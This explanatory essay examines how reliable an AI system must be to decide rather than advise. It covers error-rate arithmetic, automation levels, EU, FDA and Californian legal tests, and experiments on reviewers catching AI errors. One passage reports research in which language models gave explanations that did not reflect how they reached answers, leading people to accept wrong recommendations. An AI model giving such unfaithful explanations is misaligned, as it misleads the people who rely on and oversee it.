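# How reliable an AI system must be before it decides instead of advising

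## The argument for a stricter threshold, and its terms

An AI system provides decision support when a person judges its output before it takes effect. It is a primary decision maker when its output takes effect without anyone judging that case first. Many researchers, and some of the companies that build AI models, hold that a primary decision maker needs a much lower failure rate than a system that only advises, and that current models are still far from that rate.

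Suppose a shop uses a language model to help handle 1,000 refund requests a week, and the model gets 1 in 20 wrong, or 50 a week. If the model only drafts the decisions, and a clerk reviews them and corrects 40 of the 50 errors, ten customers get a wrong answer. If the model issues the refunds itself, all 50 do. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the clerk's review.

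### Failure, reliability and nines

The failure rate is the share of cases, or of hours or miles of use, in which the system fails by a stated definition of failure. The refund model's rate is 5% if the shop defines failure as a wrong decision, but another definition could give a different rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline's AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong. The airline would record a success if it counts bad outcomes, but a failure if it counts broken rules. The rate depends just as much on the number of cases, since fifty wrong refunds are 5% of 1,000 requests but 0.5% of 10,000. *Reliability Engineering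 for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) criticizes collections of AI incidents for rarely recording how much the systems were used.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated period or number of cases. It therefore depends on how many cases are counted. If a model has an independent 5% chance of error on each refund request, it has a 95% chance of getting one request right but only a 36% chance of getting twenty in a row right.

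Errors are often not independent, though, and an average error rate doesn't show how they are distributed. If a model always fails on the same kind of request, the shop can manage by sending that kind to the clerk. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with an agent that, given the same request and policy each time, approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. Sorting requests doesn't help there, because the same request can get either decision.

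Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that a reliability claim covers. Robustness is how well performance holds when those conditions change, whether by accident or deliberately. An example of low robustness appears in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Racing drones that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions beat them easily. Hospitals face the same problem when they use a system trained on a university hospital's patients to read medical images of veterans or people in rural areas.

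Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio. If the refund model is right on 95% of requests as first worded, and on 76% after someone rephrases them without changing their meaning, it scores 0.8. Their tests leave out deliberate attacks. This omission matters more for a system that decides than for one that advises, because a customer who wants an undeserved refund has good reason to look for wording that works, and no clerk will review the request.

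Engineers count high reliability in "nines": 99% correct is two nines, 99.9% is three. Each further nine divides the failure rate by ten.

| Correct decisions | Failure rate | Nines | Wrong decisions in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | about 1.3 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 |
| 99.9999999% | one in a billion | 9 | 0.001 |

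The tolerable failure rate is the highest rate at which people accept a system as the primary decision maker for a given task, and the margin is the factor by which the present rate must fall to reach it. If a shop tolerates a 0.1% failure rate and its model fails 5% of the time, the model's rate must fall by a factor of 50, or 1.7 nines. A rise from 80% to 95% correct looks large but is only 0.6 of a nine. In *New Paper*, their essay on an earlier draft of the agent study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each nine to take about as much effort as the one before, though they present this as a guess.

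### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A human check removes some of a system's errors before they do harm.
2. Without that check, the tolerable failure rate of the system is lower.
3. Under real conditions, current models fail far more often than the lower rate allows.
4. Nobody may assume reliability that nobody has shown.

So primary use must wait for a large improvement, even where the same model already serves well as decision support.

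The argument that removing a human check lowers the tolerable error rate is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the shop accepts ten wrong refunds in 1,000. If a clerk catches four in five errors, the model can get 50 wrong. Without the clerk it can get only ten wrong, so the tolerable rate drops from 5% to 1%. The same reasoning holds for any check that removes more errors than it adds.

The drop is small, however, because a factor of five is only 0.7 of a nine. If a model were four nines short of the reliability a task requires of a primary decision maker, this clerk would make up less than one of them, so the model would still be more than three nines short for decision support. To make up all four, the clerk could miss no more than one error in 10,000. Anyone who accepts today's models as advisers on a task, but thinks they are many nines too unreliable to decide, is therefore assuming a nearly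 perfect reviewer.

Comparisons between AI systems that advise and systems that decide often involve different tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a coding assistant that suggests a poor variable name with an agent that runs an industrial plant on its own, and they attribute the difference in required reliability to whether the system assists a person or decides. But the stakes also differ, and they account for much of the extra reliability the plant agent needs.

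The rate people will tolerate is a social judgement as well as a technical one. The National Academies committee defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, where risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. The committee points out that the same aircraft's tolerable risk differs between commercial and military service.

The claim that current models fall far short of the threshold is empirical, so it needs figures for both the reliability required and the reliability achieved. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes autonomous work. The refund model would fail 50 to 5,000 times as often as that requirement allows. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that agents built on language models are on course to meet it, mainly because their own tests found small gains in reliability over two years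 in which capability grew rapidly.

The National Academies committee describes a far wider gap. A leading image classifier is 97.0% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while safety-critical engineering commonly requires no more than one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher, a gap of about seven and a half nines, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close it.

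The comparison is striking but loose. The accuracy figure, from a 2019 paper, counts every wrong label on a single image, harmless or not, whereas aviation's one-in-a-billion target counts catastrophic failures per hour of flight. The committee also wrote about physical systems such as cars, surgical robots and power grids, based on what was known at the end of 2024, and set chatbots aside. Its figures are little help in judging how far a 2026 language model is from being reliable enough to decide refunds.

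Its explanation of the gap applies here better than its figures do. The committee argues that learning methods achieve a low average error partly by doing worse on rare cases, and that this tradeoff is unacceptable in a system that has to stay safe everywhere. A system with a good average can still do badly on unusual cases, where an unchecked error may do the most damage.

The committee also distinguishes the component from the system, which changes what "a large improvement" has to mean. A camera that misreads some objects can be combined with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), or it can output an uncertainty estimate that the vehicle uses to decide when to slow down. The whole system can then have a lower failure rate than any of its learned parts. On this view, the human check is one safeguard among several, and a developer may reach the required reliability by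 adding others instead of waiting for a better model.

Requiring that reliability be shown sets a burden of proof. Pan and colleagues say that meeting it takes a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (including hostile ones), and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence holds only while the conditions stay materially the same. When a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, someone has to test the affected parts again.

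High capability scores do not meet the burden, because two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways that the accuracy score does not show. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept it only in the limiting case, where a model is always right and therefore always consistent.

Applied strictly, the rule would permanently block primary use. The National Academies committee finds that some assumptions behind a learned component cannot be checked before deployment, most importantly the assumption that its training data varied in all the ways that unexpected future situations will. If some of the evidence can come only from use, a workable version of the rule has to permit limited use to collect it.

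### Who holds the argument, and in what form

The mildest version of the argument comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, whose fourth recommendation is that reliability requirements should scale with an agent's autonomy. They call the human reviewer a "reliability backstop" and attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, which still make plenty of mistakes, to that review. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. The recommendation sets no fixed threshold, so it allows a low bar where errors do little harm.

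Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy paper for the New Lines Institute, builds on the National Academies study but takes a harder line. He argues that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to run without human supervision where their failures would cause harm. He asks for guaranteed performance, which means at least that outputs are accurate and that the same input always yields the same output. The second requirement is stricter than a limit on the failure rate, because a model that words a correct refusal differently from one day to the next would violate it without harming anyone. Carchidi also doubts that machine learning alone can meet the standard, and he wants public funding for hybrid systems that combine it with explicit symbolic reasoning. The National Academies committee is less categorical. It expects that learned components will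 never be perfect and asks engineers to design around them.

The plainest statement from a developer comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, written in February during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei (2026) said that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In the same passage he defended partially autonomous weapons, allowed that fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work on their reliability. His reliability objection is to the current failure rate, so better models could remove it. By contrast, according to Carchidi, the defence analyst Mary Cummings would bar generative AI from any influence over the control, supervision or direction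 of weapons, which seems to exclude much decision support as well.

Critics of the argument have three main replies. First, human checks are weak. The National Academies committee itself notes that human controllers lose track of a situation and miss signs of danger, and if reviewers catch few errors, advising and deciding differ less than the argument supposes. Second, people also make mistakes. The same committee found that machine learning now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks, so a fair threshold might be the record of the person the system would replace. Third, setting the tolerable risk too low holds back useful inventions. It would have held back the Wright brothers, who accepted far more danger in the air than any airline passenger does now.

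## Where decision support ends and decision making begins

A refund model that drafts decisions for a clerk is clearly different from one that pays customers itself, but many real arrangements fall between the two. The clerk may see only the requests the model flags, have an hour to stop a payment, or be so busy that she approves everything. Which reliability threshold applies depends on the degree to which she actually judges the requests herself.

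### Levels and functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the best-known scale, with ten levels of automation, in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea robots. At level 1 the person works unaided. In the later, standard wording, the computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first and the levels differ in how much the person learns afterwards, until at level 10 the person has no part.

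A single scale of automation can't show that a system does most of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

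In the refund shop, the model might fetch the customer's order history, estimate whether the claim is genuine, pick "approve" or "deny", and send the money. Even a model that only fetches and estimates can affect the decision. If it leaves an earlier complaint out of the history, the clerk decides on incomplete information, and her freedom to choose doesn't help her notice the omission. By contrast, payment software that sends whatever amount she types in acts without a further check but doesn't choose whether to approve the refund.

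*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) considers the scope of autonomy, the range of things a system does by itself, as well as its level. It compares a robot vacuum cleaner that only finds its way around a room with one that also schedules its cleaning. Widening a system's scope can lower its level of autonomy, because the system may take on tasks that it can't do without help. So one product can be a primary decision maker for some tasks and an adviser for others, and Fisher and colleagues write that the boundary between autonomous and non-autonomous systems "is not black and white".

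### Approving, vetoing and auditing

What happens when the human does nothing is an important difference between forms of human oversight, though people often describe them all as having "a human in the loop". If a clerk who must approve every refund falls ill, the requests wait. If she can only veto a refund within an hour, the money goes out once the hour has passed. If she audits a sample at the end of the month, the money has already gone out, in some cases weeks earlier.

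A model is supporting decisions when a person must approve each case before any action is taken, provided that she really judges each one. If people only audit the decisions afterward, the model is still the primary decision maker. An audit can reveal the model's error rate and may recover some of the money lost, but it can't prevent the initial loss, so it protects best where mistakes are easy to undo.

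A veto falls in between, and how much it protects against errors depends on the reviewer's workload. The clerk who catches four in five errors raises the shop's tolerable failure rate from 1% to 5%, but only if she judges every case. If she has time to read just half the requests before the hour runs out, she catches two in five errors overall, and the tolerable rate drops to about 1.7%. That is most of the way back to the 1% limit for an unchecked system, even though the software and job titles haven't changed.

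The vehicle-style scale that Fisher and colleagues use has a similar step. Under "partial autonomy" the operator must watch continuously and be ready to intervene at once, while under "conditional autonomy" the operator can safely look away but must step in on request. An operator who looks away can catch only the failures that the system detects or happens to reveal in some other way.

### Three legal tests

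Lawmakers and regulators have had to draw a line somewhere on this continuum, and they have chosen different features to draw it by.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A narrow reading of "solely" would exempt any system whose decisions a human signs.

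The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected such a narrow reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what the information was based on, SCHUFA gave her the credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

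The court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. It relied on the German court's finding that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a "determining role", whatever the bank's staff did afterwards. The court also found that customers would be left with a gap in protection if only the bank's act counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

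Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

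The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. An identical score might fall outside Article 22 if banks treated it as one item among many. Mondaq's *With Reference to the Judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what drawing "strongly" on a score means in practice, which remains unclear. The finding also concerned only low scores, so if banks look closely at applicants with high scores, scoring is decision making for refusals but only decision support for approvals.

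American medical regulation relies instead on the clinician's ability to check the software's recommendations. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet. It must not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation.

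For that last condition, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs in the individual patient's record. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition even if it is well documented, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to use the documentation. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion.

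The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and explained the changes at a public briefing in March (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The four conditions did not change, since they are in the statute. The biggest change was to the treatment of software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA still holds that such a program fails the condition on recommendations, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. On the ten-level scale, the old line was between levels 3 and 4, and the agency now tolerates some programs at level 4.

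The FDA also stopped treating urgency as part of the condition on recommendations, and now considers it only under the condition on independent review. This changes little in practice. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. Covington notes that the FDA defined neither "time critical" nor "clinically appropriate", and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw its leniency on single answers at any time.

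Failing the FDA's test doesn't make a program a primary decision maker. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the agency's two categories as "non-device" and "device" decision support, and a doctor may well make the final decision with either. The test also concerns what the developer intends the software to allow, so a doctor accepting every suggestion without reading it doesn't by itself change the software's status.

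California's privacy rules address the human reviewer's role more directly. They apply when a business makes a significant decision using technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board approved them in July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025). The rules don't apply if a human is involved, but under the definition that Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, that person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

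The agency had earlier considered a much wider rule. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes a 2023 draft that covered any system that facilitated a human decision "in whole or in part", and a later draft that covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in one. The "key factor" wording resembles the CJEU's "determining role", but the final wording can lead to a different result from the CJEU's. A loan officer who understands the score, reads the whole file and is allowed to overrule the score seems to satisfy California's rule even if she refuses nearly every low scorer. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score could still be the decision.

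| Test | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly the final decision draws on the output | How strong is too strong |
| FDA guidance | Whether a clinician has the information and time to review the basis | Whether the clinician does review it |
| California's rules | Whether the reviewer understands the output, examines it and can change the decision | How often the reviewer does change it |

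### Hard cases

Both the CJEU and the California agency addressed a gap between the nominal decision maker, whose approval the procedure requires, and the effective one, whose output settles the result. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader argues that this gap is common in business. He writes that a recruiter, a credit officer and a procurement director each sign the final decision after a system has determined what they will see and in which order. His opinion article doesn't measure how often this happens, but his examples are a good test of the definitions.

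A hiring system receives 1,000 applications and passes 50 to a recruiter, who reads them carefully. The system provides decision support on those 50, but it is the primary decision maker for the other 950, because it rejects them without anyone reading their applications. The recruiter's record of agreeing or disagreeing with the system doesn't include the good candidates it rejected. To find those errors, the employer would have to read a sample of the rejected applications.

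**A ranked list with a default.** The FDA accepts a prioritized list of treatments as decision support, as long as the developer doesn't intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. Bader would reply that a system has already done much of the choosing once it has ranked the options and set one as the default. The person approves the default if it needs her click to take effect, but she has only a veto if it takes effect automatically at a deadline. If a manager sees only the top five of 40 suppliers, the ranking has already excluded the other 35.

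Militaries use the term "decision support" for a wide range of products. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed such systems in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* and found that vendors' products often combine awareness, planning and prediction. Some early demonstrations of tools built on language models went from identifying enemy units to sending commands directly to an unmanned vehicle, covering all four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separate.

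Probasco and colleagues also cite press reports on Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. According to those reports, the military used them as decision aids with extensive oversight before October 2023, then changed its policy. One account includes the statement "we didn't go through them one by one". If that is accurate, the systems' role changed because an organization changed its procedure. An officer who spends a few seconds on each name still approves every case, so the system is nominally at level 5. In that time the officer can confirm that a name is on the list, and perhaps that it fits a category, but can rarely examine why the system put it there. By the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions, that officer can't independently review anything. If so, the system is effectively the primary decision maker.

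When a hospital monitor sounds because a patient is deteriorating, the nurse can look at the patient, switch the alarm off and decide what to do. When it stays silent and nobody would otherwise have checked, the monitor has in effect decided that the patient gets no attention. The FDA counts failing to act because there was no prompt as one form of automation bias. The alarm adds to nurses' judgement if they still do rounds at fixed times, but it decides which patients get attention if the hospital cuts the rounds because it has the alarm.

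### A working test

In all of these cases, whether the system or the person decides is a causal question that an experiment can answer. The experimenter changes the system's output, holds everything else fixed, and measures how often the final decision changes. The system decides if the decision always changes, and the person decides alone if it never does.

The refund shop could run the test on 400 old requests. It shows each file to a clerk with a recommendation chosen at random, "approve" for half the requests and "deny" for the rest. Say the clerks pay 88% of the requests marked "approve" and 18% of those marked "deny". The difference is 70 percentage points, so the recommendation changed the outcome in roughly 70% of cases or more. It may be more because a clerk who distrusts the model and does the opposite cancels out one who follows it:

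difference = share of cases where the decision follows the output − share where it goes against it

Counting how often people agree with a system can't replace this experiment. Two clerks might each agree with the model on 95 of 100 requests, one because she nearly always clicks "accept", the other because she works out the answer herself and the model is usually right. Reversing the recommendations would reverse almost all of the first clerk's decisions and none of the second's. The same ambiguity affects the SCHUFA figure. Banks that refuse nearly all low scorers may be following the score, or they may be reacting to the same unpaid debts that lowered it. The judgment avoids the problem because the German court's question already included the causal claim, describing lenders as drawing strongly on the score.

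The test should be run separately in each direction. In the hiring filter, changing a "pass" to a "reject" always ends the application, but changing a "reject" to a "pass" only means someone reads the file. For the alarm, a useful experiment is to suppress it in a simulation and see whether anyone still comes in time.

A language model usually supplies a summary and reasons along with its recommendation, so a fair trial has to replace all of these, as well as the choice of evidence. If the shop reverses only the recommendation, the clerk sees an argument for paying followed by "deny", and she will probably notice. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models gave reasons that did not reflect how they had reached their answers, and in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Wording also matters. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there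 is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They regard the first as prediction and the second as awareness, though a commander could get both from the same data.

The experiment misses some of the system's influence. People who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than usual. Reversing a real treatment recommendation or target list would be unethical, so evidence for the most serious uses has to come from simulations and old cases. A short trial also can't detect slow change. Bader warns that employees who keep accepting a system's outputs may lose the expertise to recognize an exception, and a clerk trained entirely on the model's past decisions might pass the test while repeating the model's patterns from memory. An average can also mislead if people resist the system on routine cases but defer to it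 on the rare ones where they know least.

Heavy influence doesn't prove that anything is wrong, either. A doctor will usually act on a potassium level from a laboratory, and should, although she can't check it herself. A clerk who can verify every answer from the file will reach the same decision whatever the model recommends, so the model's measured influence on her is zero even if it saves her hours of work. To set a tolerable failure rate, the shop needs narrower measures than overall influence. It needs to know how often its clerks correct the model when it is wrong, and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one.

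## How many errors a human check removes

A reviewer can correct a system's wrong outputs but can also replace right ones with mistakes. The argument's first premise, that a human check removes errors, therefore holds only where reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### The failure rate of the pair

Let e be the system's failure rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, o, is the share of its right outputs that she turns into wrong decisions. She misses a share (1 − c) of the system's errors and spoils a share o of everything else, so:

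failure rate of the pair = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The refund model gets 5% of requests wrong (e = 5%). A careful clerk might correct 90% of those errors (c = 90%) and spoil 1% of the right answers (o = 1%). In 1,000 requests, she corrects 45 of the model's 50 errors, misses 5, and spoils 9 or 10 of the 950 right answers. Together they get 1.45% of requests wrong, and she introduced nearly two-thirds of those mistakes. To match that rate without her, the model's error rate would have to fall by a factor of about 3.4, or a little over half a nine.

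A hurried clerk might catch 30% of the system's errors (c = 30%) and wrongly overturn 5% of its correct decisions (o = 5%). If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, she misses 35 of them and adds an average of 47.5 new ones. The final error rate is then 8.25%, compared with 5% without her review, so the shop would do better to skip it.

The check removes more errors than it adds only if ec is greater than (1 − e)o. At e = 5%, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. The careful clerk, with a ratio of 90, meets this requirement, but the hurried clerk, with a ratio of 6, does not. The required ratio rises as the model improves, to 99 at an error rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Once the model's error rate drops below about 1.1%, even the careful clerk adds more errors than they remove.

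If an AI system errs at rate e, and a reviewer catches a share c of its errors but spoils a share o of its right outputs, the pair fails at a rate of o + e(1 − c − o). For any realistic reviewer, c and o add up to less than 100%, so the pair's failure rate cannot fall below o. A task that requires 99.9% reliability therefore needs a reviewer who spoils fewer than one right output in 1,000.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but a clerk who stops a few very large wrong payments may be worth having even if she wrongly denies many small ones. Also, c counts only corrections, so it excludes cases where a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another.

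### Why the catch rate varies

One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later documented in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. It can make reviewers miss even obvious errors. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

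Plausible errors are even harder to catch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. Junior trainees and non-specialists also agree with wrong outputs more often. A single catch rate is therefore an average over different kinds of error and changes with the mix.

Suppose 20 of the refund model's 50 weekly errors are obvious, such as a refund larger than the order, and the other 30 come from forged receipts that look genuine. The clerk catches 19 of the obvious errors and 6 of the rest, so her catch rate is 50% and 25 errors get through. If the developer then fixes the obvious errors, the model makes 30 errors a week, of which the clerk still catches 6 and 24 get through. The model makes 40% fewer errors, but the shop gains only one correct refund a week, because the clerk was already catching 19 of the 20 errors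 that the developer removed.

The forged receipts fool both the clerk and the model because both judge a receipt by how it looks. A clerk who gets 10% of requests wrong when working alone could correct up to 90% of the model's errors if her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but none if the two always go wrong on the same requests. Their errors overlap more when she reads the model's summary instead of the file. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an AI may add little independent information, and that people grow less vigilant after a run of accurate outputs. If so, c falls as the model improves, even if the model's errors are no harder to spot.

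The checker's time and surroundings also matter. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) discusses face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales, where it led police to 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms. Although more than nine in ten alarms were wrong, Dietterich thinks the police could make the operation reliable with careful procedures, including a human check of every alarm. He can't imagine how an officer with the same software in a body camera could do that while confronting someone who may be armed.

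### Experiments with wrong advice

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran one of the largest experiments on this, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published it in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, according to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both.

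*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants told emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means participants no longer told the two apart, and a larger fall means they worried more about the non-emergencies than the emergencies.

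Nurses working alone easily handled cases on which the algorithm struggled, so shared blind spots don't explain this collapse. It happened despite contradictory evidence on the screen. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. The experiment suggests that c can be close to zero for the most misleading outputs, but it gives no figure for c or o because participants rated their concern instead of accepting or rejecting an output.

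A randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 allows rough estimates of both rates. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered recommendations.

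These estimates assume that the unaltered advice was right and that both groups did equally well on it. The physicians who saw planted errors still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases containing them, an estimate of c. (Using the trial's adjusted difference between the groups, 18.3 points, c would be closer to 54%.) The other group got nearly 10% of cases wrong despite good advice, an estimate of o. If reviewers like these checked a model with a 5% error rate, the model and reviewer together would fail in about 11% of cases.

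*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured both rates more directly. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was correct, each group graded about 80% correctly, so o, the share of correct suggestions that readers overrode, was between 18% and 20%. Some of those overrides may be small disagreements, because the scale has several grades.

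Both of those experiments used artificial tasks, but Biro and colleagues simulated a job that many doctors already give to AI. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors (Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). That puts c at 25% to 35%, about the same as the hurried clerk's. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. These figures give no estimate of o.

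*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4's own errors instead of planted ones. It gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists, some of whom had no AI help. When the model showed its reasoning step by step, the radiologists rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but they must have corrected fewer than 37% of them. The model alone was right in 80% of cases and outperformed the radiologists it advised, so they must have replaced more right diagnoses with wrong ones than the reverse. They overrode between 6% and 9% of the right diagnoses, or at most 7.4% of all cases. They therefore corrected the model in fewer than 7.4% of all cases, while it was wrong in 20%.

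The last column of this table applies the break-even condition to each pair of rates.

| Experiment | Share of outputs that were wrong | c | o | Check helps if the model's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with planted errors | 50% | 54–62% | about 10% | 13–15% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
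| Drafted patient messages | 22% | 25–35% | unknown | unknown |
| Radiology, step-by-step reasoning | 20% | under 37% | 6–9% | more than 20% |

These rates may not hold in daily work. At least a fifth of the outputs were wrong in every experiment, and a reviewer who sees one error a month may be less alert. But doctors in a clinic can question and examine the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no systematic difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they corrected.

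### Pairs compared with machines alone

Most experiments on human-AI work plant no errors and report only average performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 of them, published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The pairs scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

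The first premise is about the second kind of comparison, where the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair outperformed both by 0.46 when the person was better. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54, so the human check added errors on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows both patterns, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors in the bird task (c) and overruled at least 5% of its correct answers in the hotel task (o). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task better than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule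 it.

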